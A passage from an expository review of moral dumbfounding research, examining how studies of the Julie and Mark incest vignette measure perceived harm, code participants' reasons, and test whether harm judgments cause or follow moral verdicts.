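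Some of those standpoints concern consequences. Jacobson calls the birth control a red herring because the real danger is that the siblings will irreparably damage their relationship as brother and sister. A person could also judge character, and ask what kind of brother would take that risk because it seemed interesting and fun. In earlier studies by Royzman's group, students called the siblings impulsive and irresponsible. A person could also apply a rule. They may support the taboo on incest because families do better with it, and condemn every breach, just as people condemn a broken promise even when no harm results.

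Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, show how Haidt's story makes such reasons hard to express. Even the setting in France rules out the objection that the act is illegal, because French law permits sex between consenting adult siblings. Haidt gives weight to every detail except the opening statement that the two are brother and sister. In one book he asks about two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings", as though this were incidental. Following Jacobson, Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that for many respondents it is the central fact. These respondents have a clear objection, and become confused because the interviewer insists on describing the case as consensual sex between adults when they see it as incest.

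A reason that a philosopher could give for a verdict may not be the student's own reason, but there is some evidence that it often is, at least when the reason is a rule. In Study 2, six students began with bare statements such as "It's immoral", which the 2000 manuscript counts as unsupported declarations. When the interviewer asked them to elaborate, all six explained that incest breaks a moral norm and that this was incest. In Study 3, students who had made such statements in the first survey were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. This suggests that they had been stating a principle briefly rather than failing to find one.

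Whether that makes them less dumbfounded depends on whether "incest is wrong" counts as a reason for saying that *this* incest was wrong. Haidt's group treated it as a restatement of the verdict. If they are right, the same complaint applies to everybody, since a person who says that cruelty is wrong will also run out of reasons if an interviewer keeps asking "why?" But if any general rule counts as a reason, almost nobody who can name a rule could be dumbfounded, and the finding that dumbfounding is rare would follow from the definition. Royzman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking each student which standard they hold, because a student who has endorsed the harm principle can't then give a bare rule as a reason.

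These reasons have different consequences for a two-part test. If a participant disbelieves the happy ending or objects to the risk, the verdict may rest on harm, and "harmless but wrong" misdescribes the person's view. If the participant objects to the siblings' character or to rule-breaking in itself, they have a reason, so they are not dumbfounded, but their verdict does not rest on harm. Royzman and colleagues gave the 1993 flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania and found a few such cases. The 27% who called it wrong to clean a bathroom with the flag cited respect for the nation's history rather than harm to anyone.

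People may condemn a harmless act because it breaks a rule, yet value that rule because it prevents harm. In Study 3, the researchers asked students who thought norm violations inherently wrong to explain why, and about 71% appealed to bad consequences for people in general. Researchers who ask only about Julie and Mark will record these students as people for whom harm doesn't matter.

### Wording and timing the check

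A researcher who wants to know whether people can judge an act wrong while believing it harmless has to decide which kind of harm to ask about, because no single question covers every kind.

| Kind of question | Possible wording | Someone who sees no harm here may still object that |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | By the end of the story, has anyone been hurt? | one of them will regret it next year |
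| Expected harm | Do you think anyone will be hurt later because of this? | they were lucky |
| Risk | When they decided to do it, how likely was it that someone would get hurt? | brothers and sisters should not do this |
| Credulity check | The story says that it made them feel closer. Do you think that is true? | some harm will come that the story does not mention |

If there is room for only two questions, expected harm and risk are the better choice for stories like this one. Most readers can work out the intended answer about actual harm from the text, so their answers are weak evidence of what they believe. The risk question should ask how likely harm was. Stanley and colleagues instead asked how likely it was that there *could have been* harmful consequences, and a careful reader might give a high rating because harm was possible, even if improbable.

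Royzman's later studies asked whether students were "able to believe" that the act was harmless. Someone may be able to believe a claim without believing it, and a yes-or-no answer groups people who have slight doubts with people who are certain of serious harm. A scale from 0 to 100, as used in Study 1, avoids the second problem. It also helps to ask about particular harms, because the question about the relationship distinguished people who condemned the act from people who approved of it, while the general question about bad consequences barely did.

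The verdict question also needs careful wording. Kronqvist and Elgabsi point out that the 2000 manuscript asked whether it was "wrong" for the siblings to have sex, while Haidt's 2001 article asks whether it was "OK" for them to make love. They argue that "wrong" directs people towards rules more than "OK" does. But "OK" can mislead too, as it did with the man in Study 3 who had only been reporting what society thinks. Asking him "Do you personally think it was wrong?" would have revealed his own view without an interview.

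Asking about harm before the verdict draws attention to harm and may lead people to condemn the act on that basis, much as Stanley's list of mishaps did. Asking directly after the verdict encourages people to justify what they have just said. Waiting four weeks weakens both effects, but people may change their minds in the meantime. If a delay is impractical, researchers can randomly assign half of the participants to answer the harm questions first and the other half to give their verdict first. If the two halves give similar answers, the order probably made little difference.

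It is safer to collect the answers in writing, before anyone argues with the participants, and to tell them to give their own view even where it contradicts the story. Participants who approve of the act should answer too. In Study 2, the answers of the seven approvers showed that disbelief in a happy ending was almost as common among them as among the other participants. An ordinary comparison story, such as one about two unrelated friends, would show how much disbelief to expect when there is no taboo.

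A strict check requires a large initial sample. Only 14 of Royzman's 53 students accepted that the act was harmless and also accepted the harm principle, so a researcher who wanted 100 such people from a similar population would need to recruit about 380.

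## Testing whether people apply the harm principle they state

The strict check leaves so few people because it counts everyone who doubts the siblings' happy ending as having a reason. McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) that a person can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their verdict. In their example, Pat and John are bored, but Pat decides against a swim because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John agrees, and adds that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition. Pat endorses this reason too, but he had decided before he heard it. Likewise, a student who says she cannot believe that the siblings' relationship will survive intact may be agreeing with a worry she has just got from the researcher's question.

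McHugh and colleagues therefore attribute a verdict to a reason only if the person can state the reason without prompting and applies it to other cases. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because one of them might get hurt should also object when other people risk getting hurt.

### Replacing the interviewer with a screen

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the dumbfounding interview and then turned it into a computer task. Participants judge four stories: Julie and Mark, the cannibal, Heinz, and one in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley heading for five others. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same materials, describes the steps for each story.

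1. Participants rate the act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right) and say how confident they are.
2. They read three counterarguments to common reasons for condemning it. After each, they say whether they still think the act is wrong and whether they have a reason.
3. They answer a critical question. For Julie and Mark, it states that their behaviour harmed no one and asks how anything could be wrong with it.
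4. They rate the act again and fill in the questionnaire from the 2000 interview.

The critical question has three possible answers: "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". People who choose the third must type their reason. McHugh and colleagues count people as dumbfounded only if they choose the second.

People feel less pressure answering on a screen than answering an interviewer, but they still read in the critical question that nobody was harmed. A participant who objects to the act because of harm may conclude that this reason is no longer "valid" and choose the middle answer because they have no other reason to give. Royzman's students similarly crossed out reasons they still believed.

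McHugh and colleagues also recorded unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". In the 2017 interviews, the rate was 9%, against 17% for admissions. Their first computer task offered a declaration as the dumbfounded answer, and rates were high for every story. When they replaced it with an admission, the rate was 20% in a college sample and 16% in an online sample. Counting the declarations that people typed in their own words as dumbfounding raised these rates by half or more, to 32% and 24%.

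McHugh and colleagues have some evidence for counting declarations, such as "It's just wrong", as dumbfounding. In their interviews, people who made declarations spent about as much of the time silent, smiling or laughing as people who admitted having no reason. Royzman and colleagues read declarations as short appeals to a rule, and the students who spelled out that rule when asked support this reading.

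The computer tasks give Royzman's group a little more support. If "it's just wrong" and "I can't think of a reason" expressed the same state of mind, swapping one for the other should have made little difference. But some people who have no reason will choose the declaration because they dislike admitting it, so a declaration alone doesn't show whether the person is avoiding that admission. In their later studies, McHugh and colleagues count only admissions, so they probably miss some dumbfounded people.

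### Endorsing a reason, stating it and applying it

The 2020 paper reports three studies of the Julie and Mark story, with 723 participants in total. Most were online workers paid half a dollar, and the rest came from two colleges in Limerick. Before reading the story, participants chose between the harm principle and the view that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. They then gave a verdict and typed a reason for it. The counterarguments and the critical question came next, followed by Royzman's two credulity questions.

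McHugh and colleagues compared three rules for deciding who had a reason and so could not be dumbfounded.

- **Endorsement.** This is Royzman's rule. It excludes people who call norm violations inherently wrong, and people who cannot believe one of the story's two claims of harmlessness.
- **Statement.** This rule excludes people only if they also gave the reason they endorsed, harm or a norm, in their own words. The researchers accepted Royzman's view for this purpose and treated declarations as statements of a norm.
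- **Application.** This rule adds a condition for harm. It excludes people on grounds of harm only if they also condemn boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and any activity that could harm either of the two people doing it.

The table gives the number who admitted having no reason, out of everyone who remained under each rule.

| Study | No exclusions | Endorsement | Statement | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
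| First | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| Second | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| Third | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

Only one of the 111 people in the second study condemned all three of the other activities. That person had also endorsed and stated harm as a reason, so they were the only one to pass every test. McHugh and colleagues conclude that a general harm principle probably doesn't underlie moral judgement, though narrower harm principles might.

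The denominators in the table include people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act and so had no condemnation to be dumbfounded about. Readers can remove them using the published counts. Across the three studies, 118 people remained under the endorsement rule, and 85 of them had said nothing was wrong. Of the 33 who condemned the act, 11 admitted having no reason and 22 said they had a valid one. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for this one-third rate runs from about 18% to 52%, and a few may have clicked carelessly. Still, dumbfounding seems fairly common among people who condemn the siblings and endorse neither reason, and Royzman's one in 53 mainly reflects how few such people there are.

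McHugh and colleagues argue that their own rules are more accurate because they wrongly exclude fewer people. Of the 183 participants who said there was nothing wrong with the act, the endorsement rule excluded 98 for having a reason to condemn it, while the statement rule excluded only 11. But this improvement is little evidence of how well the rule works for people who condemn the act. The researchers asked everyone to explain their own verdict, so those who approved had no occasion to give a reason for disapproving.

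About 94% of the people who condemned the act endorsed one of the two reasons, compared with 54% of those who saw nothing wrong with it. Endorsing a reason is clearly related to the verdict, as Royzman's group would expect. But so many people who saw nothing wrong also endorsed a reason that endorsement cannot show that any one person's verdict is based on it.

The statement rule probably errs in the other direction. People asked once for a reason often write the first one that occurs to them, so someone who expects the siblings to suffer may write only "they're brother and sister". If the endorsement rule misses some dumbfounded people and the statement rule includes some who have reasons, then between 2% and 10% of all participants in the third study were dumbfounded.

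### Why someone might excuse boxing

The questions about boxing and rugby don't test the harm principle that participants read at the start, because that principle covers only breaches of a moral norm. Boxing breaks no established norm, so a person can consistently accept the principle, expect Julie and Mark to suffer, and enjoy boxing.

McHugh and colleagues tested a broader rule, that it is wrong for two people to do something that may cause harm. They formulated it themselves because Royzman's group had not specified what kinds of harm count. Few people would accept the rule after thinking about it, since it condemns football and most driving. Consistent with this, participants who had just considered boxing or contact sports judged harmful activities in general less harshly than those who answered the general question first. Participants may hold no general rule about harm, or they may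 hold one with exceptions they don't think of until somebody mentions them.

People usually excuse boxers because both have agreed to the fight and know the risks, but Julie and Mark also agreed. Someone who excuses the boxers for this reason but condemns the siblings needs to point to another difference. They might say that a damaged family is worse than a broken nose, or that parents suffer too. If they can't name one, the risk of harm is probably not their main objection. An investigator who finds that someone judges similar cases differently should ask why before concluding that the person has no principle.

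Researchers can test whether participants apply the harm principle they read by checking whether they condemn other harmless breaches of a norm. A person violates the principle if they endorse it, agree that nobody suffers when a woman cuts up an old flag, and still call the act wrong.

In a later paper, *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) suggest why people might state principles they don't follow. They think people learn what is wrong the same way they learn other categories, by sorting one case after another. A person who has repeatedly classed hitting and kicking as wrong may come to class harming people in general as wrong. This principle summarises the person's earlier verdicts, although it looks like a rule that produced them.

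People class taboo acts as wrong as reliably as they do other wrongs, but they rarely discuss them, so they get little practice at giving reasons. McHugh and colleagues give the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that in 2016 took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. This theory explains why people condemn incest and excuse boxing, but the theory that they follow a harm principle with exceptions explains this too.

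*Unfounded dumbfounding* (Guglielmo, 2018) disputes the evidence for dumbfounding on other grounds. According to its subtitle, harm and purity undermine that evidence. Purity here means the concern that some acts degrade or contaminate the people who do them. The researchers in the 2020 studies looked for only two kinds of reason in what people wrote, harm and norms. A participant could therefore write that the siblings had degraded themselves, fail to defend this against the counterarguments, and count as dumbfounded despite having given a reason. The published counts don't show how many participants did this, but coding purity as a third kind of reason would.

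### China, India and the Middle East

Until 2023, published studies of dumbfounding had used only Western participants. McHugh and colleagues then recruited Chinese students at Luoyang Normal University, Indian adults, and, through a university in Dubai, people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. For the last group, they replaced the incest and cannibal stories, which might have caused offence, with the 1993 stories about the family dog and the promise to a dying mother.

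The table shows the share of people who admitted having no reason for condemning the act.

| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| Pushing someone off the bridge | 21% | 26% | 23% |
| Julie and Mark | 17% | 18% | |
| The cannibal | 31% | 24% | |
| The broken promise | | | 10% |
| The family dog | | | 19% |

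A further 123 Chinese students read only the cannibal story, and 38% of them admitted they had no reason. Some people in the last column skipped stories, so its percentages cover only those who answered the critical question. The published percentages are lower (such as 16% for the dog) because McHugh and colleagues divided by all 253 participants. They also report that 256 of 513 participants gave a dumbfounded answer at least once, but their samples add up to 599, which makes the share 43%.

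These results show that people outside the West also admit to having no reason for a verdict, but the samples were narrow. All participants were students, graduates or people recruited through a university, and those in the Indian sample and the mainly Middle Eastern sample answered in English. The 1993 interviews suggest that student samples may make countries look more alike than they are.

The answers about the bridge are the most surprising. A person who condemns pushing someone to their death can give the victim's death as a reason, yet about a quarter of the Indian sample said they couldn't think of one. They can hardly have believed the act was harmless. Perhaps they felt unable to answer the argument that it saved five lives. McHugh and colleagues regard such results as support for their theory, which predicts dumbfounding about many kinds of act. But if people also choose "I can't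 think of a reason" when the harm is obvious, choosing it doesn't show that their verdict is independent of harm. The 2023 surveys had no credulity check, so they can't show what participants believed about harm in the other stories.

### Coding one set of answers

Suppose that a participant called Nora gives these answers about Julie and Mark:

- Breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone is harmed.
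- What the siblings did was wrong: 2 on the scale from 1 to 7.
- Her reason, in her own words, is "It would ruin things between them."
- After the counterarguments, she chooses "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason."
- She is not able to believe that the night will leave the relationship undamaged.
- Boxing and rugby are fine, and risky activities in general are neither right nor wrong.

| Coding rule | Result for Nora |
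|---|---|
| Count admissions of having no reason | Dumbfounded |
| Count admissions and unsupported declarations | Dumbfounded |
| Endorsement | Excluded, because she expects harm |
| Statement | Excluded, because she expects harm and wrote about it |
| Application | Dumbfounded, because she accepts boxing and rugby |

If Nora had instead claimed a valid reason and then typed "it's just wrong", only the rule that counts declarations would make her dumbfounded.

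The third study had participants like Nora. When McHugh and colleagues moved from the statement rule to the application rule, 51 people came back into the count, 17 of whom had admitted having no reason. All 51 had written about harm and said they couldn't believe the story's assurances. They account for the entire rise from 18% to 20% in the table. They are poor examples of people whose verdicts don't rest on harm, so the figure under the statement rule is the better guide.

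### What to record

A reader can recompute a rate under any of these rules if the investigator publishes one row of data for each participant. McHugh and colleagues have put the data for the 2020 and 2023 studies online, along with their analysis scripts. Each row should contain:

- every verdict the person gave, with its place in the order of questions;
- their reasons, word for word, from before and after the counterarguments;
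- their answer to the critical question, including "There is nothing wrong";
- their answer to each question about harm, kept separate and unconverted into "has a reason" or "has none";
- their verdicts on the comparison cases, and whether they thought those cases harmful;
- any questions they skipped.

The investigator should also publish the exact wording of the counterarguments, because a person can run out of reasons only after someone has ruled some out. Two people should code the typed reasons independently, without seeing the other answers, and report how often they agreed. They are most likely to disagree about replies like "It's wrong, they're brother and sister."

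## Working out whether perceived harm produces the verdict or follows from it

A coding rule can show that a person's reason fits their verdict, but not which came first. In Royzman's third study, students who expected the night to damage the siblings' relationship were much more likely to condemn it. At least three accounts would explain that correlation.

On a harm-first account, a student expects the siblings to suffer and so concludes that they did wrong. On a verdict-first account, she condemns them and then expects them to suffer, perhaps because she thinks wrongdoing usually ends badly or because she wants support for her view. On a common-cause account, something else produces both answers. Revulsion might make the act seem both wrong and dangerous, or she may have grown up hearing that incest is wrong and that it ruins families, without inferring either claim from the other.

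All three accounts predict that people who see more harm in an act will condemn it more. Their predictions differ once a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| What the researcher changes | Harm-first | Verdict-first | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act seems more harmful | Verdict gets harsher | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same |
| The act seems more wrong, for a reason unrelated to harm | Harm answer stays the same | Harm answer rises | Harm answer stays the same |
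| The suspected common cause, such as disgust, gets stronger | Both rise only if disgust makes the act look harmful | Both rise only if disgust affects the verdict | Both rise |

Changing disgust is the least decisive of these tests. In Haidt's model, for example, disgust produces the verdict and people look for a victim afterwards, so more disgust should raise both answers even though the verdict comes first.

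In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) distinguishes theories in which people work out who caused an outcome, and whether it was intended, before they judge from theories in which an early sense that someone is bad influences those perceptions. He notes that the two are not strictly incompatible, so both can be true of the same person. For example, someone may condemn a driver for hitting a cyclist and then decide that such a man must have been speeding.

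### The theory of dyadic morality

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues have built a theory in which perceived harm leads to moral verdicts and moral verdicts lead to perceived harm. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, introduce it with a sentence about a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. The word is made up, but readers immediately think the man did something immoral. Since they can't be remembering a rule against gishing, they must be responding to the structure of the event, in which one person acts on purpose and a vulnerable person suffers.

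According to the theory, people judge acts by how closely they resemble this template, the moral dyad. The dyad consists of an agent who acts intentionally, a patient who can be hurt, and damage that the agent causes to the patient. In the theory, "harm" means all three together, so an earthquake that kills people doesn't count as harm, because there is no intentional agent.

Each part is a matter of degree. People strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face, because he can plan, she can suffer, and the blow obviously hurts her. They hardly condemn a one-year-old who squashes an ant. A drug company that raises the price of a life-saving medicine seems worse than one that sells the drug to an intermediary who then raises the price, because the second company causes the harm less directly.

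Each part also depends on perception. Schein and Gray agree with Turiel about the widow who eats fish. Like him, they hold that cultures condemn different acts largely because they see different victims. The victim can be a soul, a family or a nation.

In Schein and Gray's view, condemnation needs a broken norm and a negative feeling as well as perceived harm. An adult who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but Schein and Gray doubt that anyone regards this as seriously immoral.

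In this theory, perceived harm and moral condemnation each cause the other. When an act looks harmful, people judge it wrong. When they already think an act is wrong, perhaps because their parents said so, they tend to infer a victim even if none is apparent, which Gray's group calls dyadic completion. Over years of conversation, each judgement strengthens the other in what Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. They quote a nineteenth-century claim, repeated by the cereal maker Dr Kellogg, that not even plague, war or smallpox had been as disastrous for humanity as masturbation. They present this as condemnation based on harm, but the loop also allows for a man who first learned that masturbation was a sin and then came to believe it harmed many people.

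Because the theory combines the harm-first and verdict-first accounts, evidence for either direction fits it. It does rule out a stable verdict without perceived harm. Schein and Gray predict that verdicts without perceived harm will be "rare, unstable, and maintained only with effortful reasoning".

### What quick answers can show

Gray, Schein and Ward tested dyadic completion in five studies, published in 2014 as *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. In the first, people judged acts that psychologists usually classify as harmless wrongs and said whether the acts had victims. Some answered under time pressure, and they saw more victims than the others did. If people invent victims to defend a verdict, and this takes effort, time pressure should have led them to see fewer. In the remaining studies, which used less direct measures, such acts brought harm to mind and made people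 perceive more suffering.

The time-pressure result is evidence against the view that people find victims only through deliberate rationalisation, but it isn't evidence that they see victims before reaching a verdict. The paper's subtitle, *Automatic Dyadic Completion From Sin to Suffering*, describes the opposite order, and people can infer harm from wrongness as quickly as they infer wrongness from harm. People in a hurry may also be judging incest in general, without taking in the details that make a particular case harmless.

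Schein and Gray report response times that they think favour the harm-first direction. Participants took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. Their times for classifying the same acts as immoral rose in a matching pattern. When people judged issues such as pornography, they answered questions about harm at least as fast as questions about morality, as one would expect if harm fed into the moral judgement. But speed is weak evidence of causal order. A person may notice that a lemon is yellow before recalling that it is sour, even though the colour doesn't cause the taste.

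Studies of what people associate with wrongdoing may also fail to show how people judge it. Schein and Gray found that more than 90% of people asked to name something morally wrong chose a harmful act, such as murder or abuse. *Representations of moral violations* distinguishes the features people associate with a category from how they decide what belongs to it. Most people associate balls with bouncing, for instance, but easily recognise a bocce ball, which barely bounces, as a ball. Harm may likewise be typical of wrongs without being what people look for when they judge Julie and Mark.

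Schein and Gray also reinterpret the 1993 interviews. Among adults who heard the story about the siblings who kiss, 59% named a victim, 64% wanted the pair stopped or punished, and 45% thought the act universally wrong. They say their theory predicts this close match. Similar percentages in a group don't show that the people who named a victim were the same people who condemned the act. The kissing story was also the exception in a study where many respondents condemned acts they had just called harmless.

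Gray's group replies that perceiving harm is intuitive and that judging a taboo act harmless takes effort, so a respondent who says "no one was hurt" after some thought may still have perceived harm at first. That may be true of some respondents, but if a considered denial of harm never counts against the theory, interviews can't refute it and other evidence is needed.

### How broadly to define harm

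In an early statement of the theory, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) claimed that people understand all moral transgressions, even those that seem to harm nobody, as an agent's action plus someone's suffering. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that this would mean no act could offend anyone morally unless they thought it caused suffering. They added that calling harm the "essence" of morality does not describe a psychological process. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admired the theory's simplicity but doubted that it could account for several recent findings.

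Schein and Gray concede that the early claims went beyond the evidence. They now describe a statistical relationship that allows exceptions. They also count risk as perceived harm, so their theory covers the drunk driver who gets home safely.

Each addition makes it harder to find an act the theory can't explain. In an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, supporters of a rival theory accuse Gray's group of a "bait-and-switch". They say the group's papers support only a weak hypothesis, in which harm includes damage to a person, a group, an institution or a spirit. If almost any objection can count as a belief about harm, we should expect to find harm behind every objection.

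The dyadic side replies that people who object to taboo acts often see real victims. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Gray's group recalls a Southern Baptist preacher who wrote to thank them for recognising, in a newspaper article, that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. In a 2025 review, *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Samuel Pratt argue that perceptions of harm everywhere draw on the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, while culture determines who can be hurt and how.

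The reply is partly fair. A researcher who counts only physical injury and visible distress as harm will wrongly record the preacher as someone who condemns harmless acts. But people can also say "it harms society" just to repeat that "it's wrong". To tell a belief about harm from a restated verdict, a researcher has to decide in advance which kinds of harm count and ask who suffers and how.

Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, asked 700 adults in the United States separately how much poor health harms the unhealthy person, other individuals and society. They then asked how far each person regarded health as a moral issue. Perceived harm to other individuals predicted the moral answers well (a standardised coefficient of 0.50, where 0 means no relationship). Harm to oneself (0.00), harm to society (0.05) and general sensitivity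 to disgust (0.01) barely predicted them. When they asked another 196 people about eight specific issues, such as smoking and flu shots, harm to others was again the only kind of harm that predicted moral judgments, except on access to health insurance.

These results show that the theory can be tested, since two of the three kinds of harm did not have the predicted effect. They also pose a problem for its broadest version. In the 1993 interviews, most of the victims that adults named were the people who committed the acts. If harm to oneself does as little to moralise taboo acts as it does to moralise health, perceived harm to those victims explains little of the condemnation.

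The success of harm to others as a predictor also needs some caution. One item in that measure stated that unhealthy people "set a harmful example for those around them", and another that they tend to act harmfully toward others. Someone who agrees with these statements is already criticising unhealthy people, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same opinion twice.

### Harmful acts that people accept

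Schein and Gray claim that people never seem to call an act both obviously harmful and obviously permissible, unless there is an excuse such as self-defence. Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow disputed this in 2022. *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (Kürthy and Sousa, 2024) summarises Royzman and Borislow's studies as showing that, whatever condition a theory adds to harm, some harmful acts meet it and people still do not judge them immoral.

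For example, a woman might open a café opposite a struggling competitor, intending to take his customers, and put him out of business. She acts on purpose, he is vulnerable, and she causes the damage. Many people would feel sorry for him without thinking she had done anything wrong.

Royzman and Borislow explain such cases with a "Database of Exemplars", in which people judge a new act against remembered examples rather than a single template for all wrongs. This account closely resembles the learned-association theory that McHugh and colleagues proposed. If people have often heard theft condemned and seldom heard competition condemned, they will object when someone steals a shop's till but accept it when a competitor puts the shop out of business, even when the owner loses more in the second case.

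Kürthy and Sousa argue instead that people judge a harmful act wrong when they also see it as unjust. They adapted Royzman and Borislow's design to measure perceived injustice, then manipulated perceived injustice in a second study, and concluded that both results supported their explanation. Royzman and Borislow replied that these results fit the database account equally well, and that two of their earlier studies still count against the injustice account.

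Ratings of injustice, like ratings of harm, may follow from the verdict rather than produce it, partly because "unjust" is so close in meaning to "wrong". A customer who calls the new café unjust may already have condemned its owner. Researchers can avoid this problem by manipulating a fact, such as whether the owner spread lies about her competitor's kitchen, and letting participants decide for themselves what is unjust.

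Cases like the café show that perceived harm isn't enough for a verdict of "wrong", but they don't settle whether people can reach that verdict without perceiving harm, which is the question raised by the Julie and Mark case.

### Purity as a separate basis

The rival theory is moral foundations theory, which grew out of Haidt's work and Shweder's studies in India. It proposes several innate sources of moral concern, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory holds that purity began as a defence against poisonous food and diseased corpses, then extended to symbolic contamination. It links purity to disgust and treats it as distinct from harm, so a person could condemn Julie and Mark because the act seems degrading, without perceiving a victim. Haidt and Craig Joseph have also described a weaker version, in which people are only born ready to moralise certain concerns.

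Some evidence for separate processes comes from how people weigh intention. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that people condemn accidental killing much less than murder, but that the difference between accidental and deliberate incest is smaller. Schein and Gray reply that people consider murder far worse than incest to begin with, so an innocent intention can reduce their condemnation by more. A fair comparison would match incest with a harmful act that people condemn equally.

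Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, challenge the concept of purity. Only three moral psychology articles mentioned purity in their titles or abstracts between 1990 and 2004, but 215 did in the next 15 years. They found about nine meanings of the word in this literature, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. They conclude that people do talk about purity when they moralise, but that there is little evidence that it is one coherent thing and no good evidence that it has a mechanism of its own. They think the meanings vary so much because researchers define purity as the absence of obvious harm to another person.

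This is a strong case against a single purity mechanism, though it comes from a group that defends the competing theory. It doesn't show that purity concerns rest on harm. One person may object to a defaced Bible out of reverence, and another may object to incest because siblings owe each other a different kind of love. These objections have little in common, and neither requires a victim. Gray's group also defines harm to cover very different cases, from a slap to the damnation of a soul. They would answer that harm has a positive definition, in terms of an agent, a patient and damage, and that purity has none.

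### Changing disgust and changing harm

The common-cause account is easiest to test when someone names the cause, and the usual candidate is disgust. In the experiments by Stanley and colleagues, the verdict was more closely related to disgust than to perceived risk in five of six stories. If disgust directly makes verdicts harsher, people who are made to feel disgusted should judge more harshly.

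In a 2015 meta-analysis, *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined experiments that tested whether people judge an act more harshly when something unrelated to it, such as a bad smell in the room, disgusts them. On average, disgust made verdicts harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which is very little. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, and the effect disappeared once Landy and Goodwin corrected for this.

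So not every source of disgust affects moral judgement. Disgust at the act itself may still do so, because participants can attribute their disgust at a smell to the bins, but not the revulsion they feel on reading about the siblings. Gray's group has proposed that people take this kind of disgust as a sign that the act is harmful, and condemn it for that reason. Perceived harm would then come before the verdict, and a smell in the room should make no difference.

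Aversion to the action itself is another candidate, besides disgust. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) describe a real case from 1884 in which a ship's captain cut the throat of an unconscious cabin boy. A reader's horror may come from empathy with the boy. It may also come from aversion to the thought of drawing a knife across somebody's neck. Violent actions usually cause suffering as well, so this aversion could produce the verdict even though harm and condemnation nearly always occur together.

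Pratt and colleagues manipulated harm and disgust in the same experiment. Their 196 participants read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded community festival while ill. In half the versions a doctor has told Jordan that the illness is extremely contagious, and in the other half that it poses no risk to anyone. Independently, Jordan either looks normal or is covered in boils and rashes, some of them oozing. Participants rated how harmful and how disgusting the behaviour was, and how much they saw it as a moral issue.

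Whether the illness was contagious accounted for about a third of the variation in how strongly people moralised the visit, while the boils accounted for 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Because each participant was randomly assigned a version to read, the difference in diagnosis must have caused the difference in ratings.

However, the diagnosis changed something besides the amount of harm. A person who goes out knowing they are contagious also breaks a familiar rule about staying at home, and participants may have been responding partly to that. The test of disgust was also limited, because Jordan's skin is disgusting but going to a festival is not a disgusting act like eating human flesh. We can therefore infer little about the cannibal story from the result.

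In a further experiment, Pratt and colleagues used a choice that hardly anyone moralises. They told 282 people that Jordan had started or stopped taking sleep medication, and asked for their opinion. The participants then read that this choice leads to 2,000 additional traffic deaths a year through drowsy driving, or that it prevents 2,000, and answered again.

The average tendency to treat sleep medication as a moral issue rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the second text described deaths caused or deaths prevented. No group read a second text without deaths in it, so some of this small rise might come from answering the same questions twice. The verdicts are better evidence because only the assigned text differed between the groups. People who read about deaths caused came to see Jordan's behaviour as morally worse, and people who read about deaths prevented came to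 see it as better.

These experiments show that information about harm can change a verdict. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies this, and Schein and Gray themselves call the causal power of harm largely uncontroversial. The dispute is about whether harm supports the verdicts on acts that people already condemn. To show that it does, a researcher has to remove the harm and see whether people still condemn the act. That is much harder, because many readers don't believe a story in which incest hurts nobody.

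### Manipulations that separate the accounts

A researcher can avoid existing opinions by inventing a custom. Suppose that participants read about an island where people rarely whistle after dark. Each participant also reads one further sentence, chosen at random:

- Whistling after dark wakes the island's babies, who then fall ill.
- The islanders' oldest song calls whistling after dark a grave wrong.
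- People whistle after dark through the bones of rotting fish.
- People usually whistle after dark in pairs.

Everyone then says whether the whistling is wrong and whether it hurts anyone. The sentence about pairs provides a baseline. If the babies make the verdict harsher, perceived harm can produce a verdict. If the song makes people see more harm, a verdict can produce perceived harm, although some participants may instead be guessing that the songwriter had seen somebody get hurt. If the fish bones raise both answers, disgust may affect each one directly, or it may affect one through the other. Changing harm and disgust together, as Pratt and colleagues did, helps tell these last two possibilities apart. If disgust affects the verdict only by making the whistling look harmful, it should have little effect once every participant is sure that nobody gets hurt.

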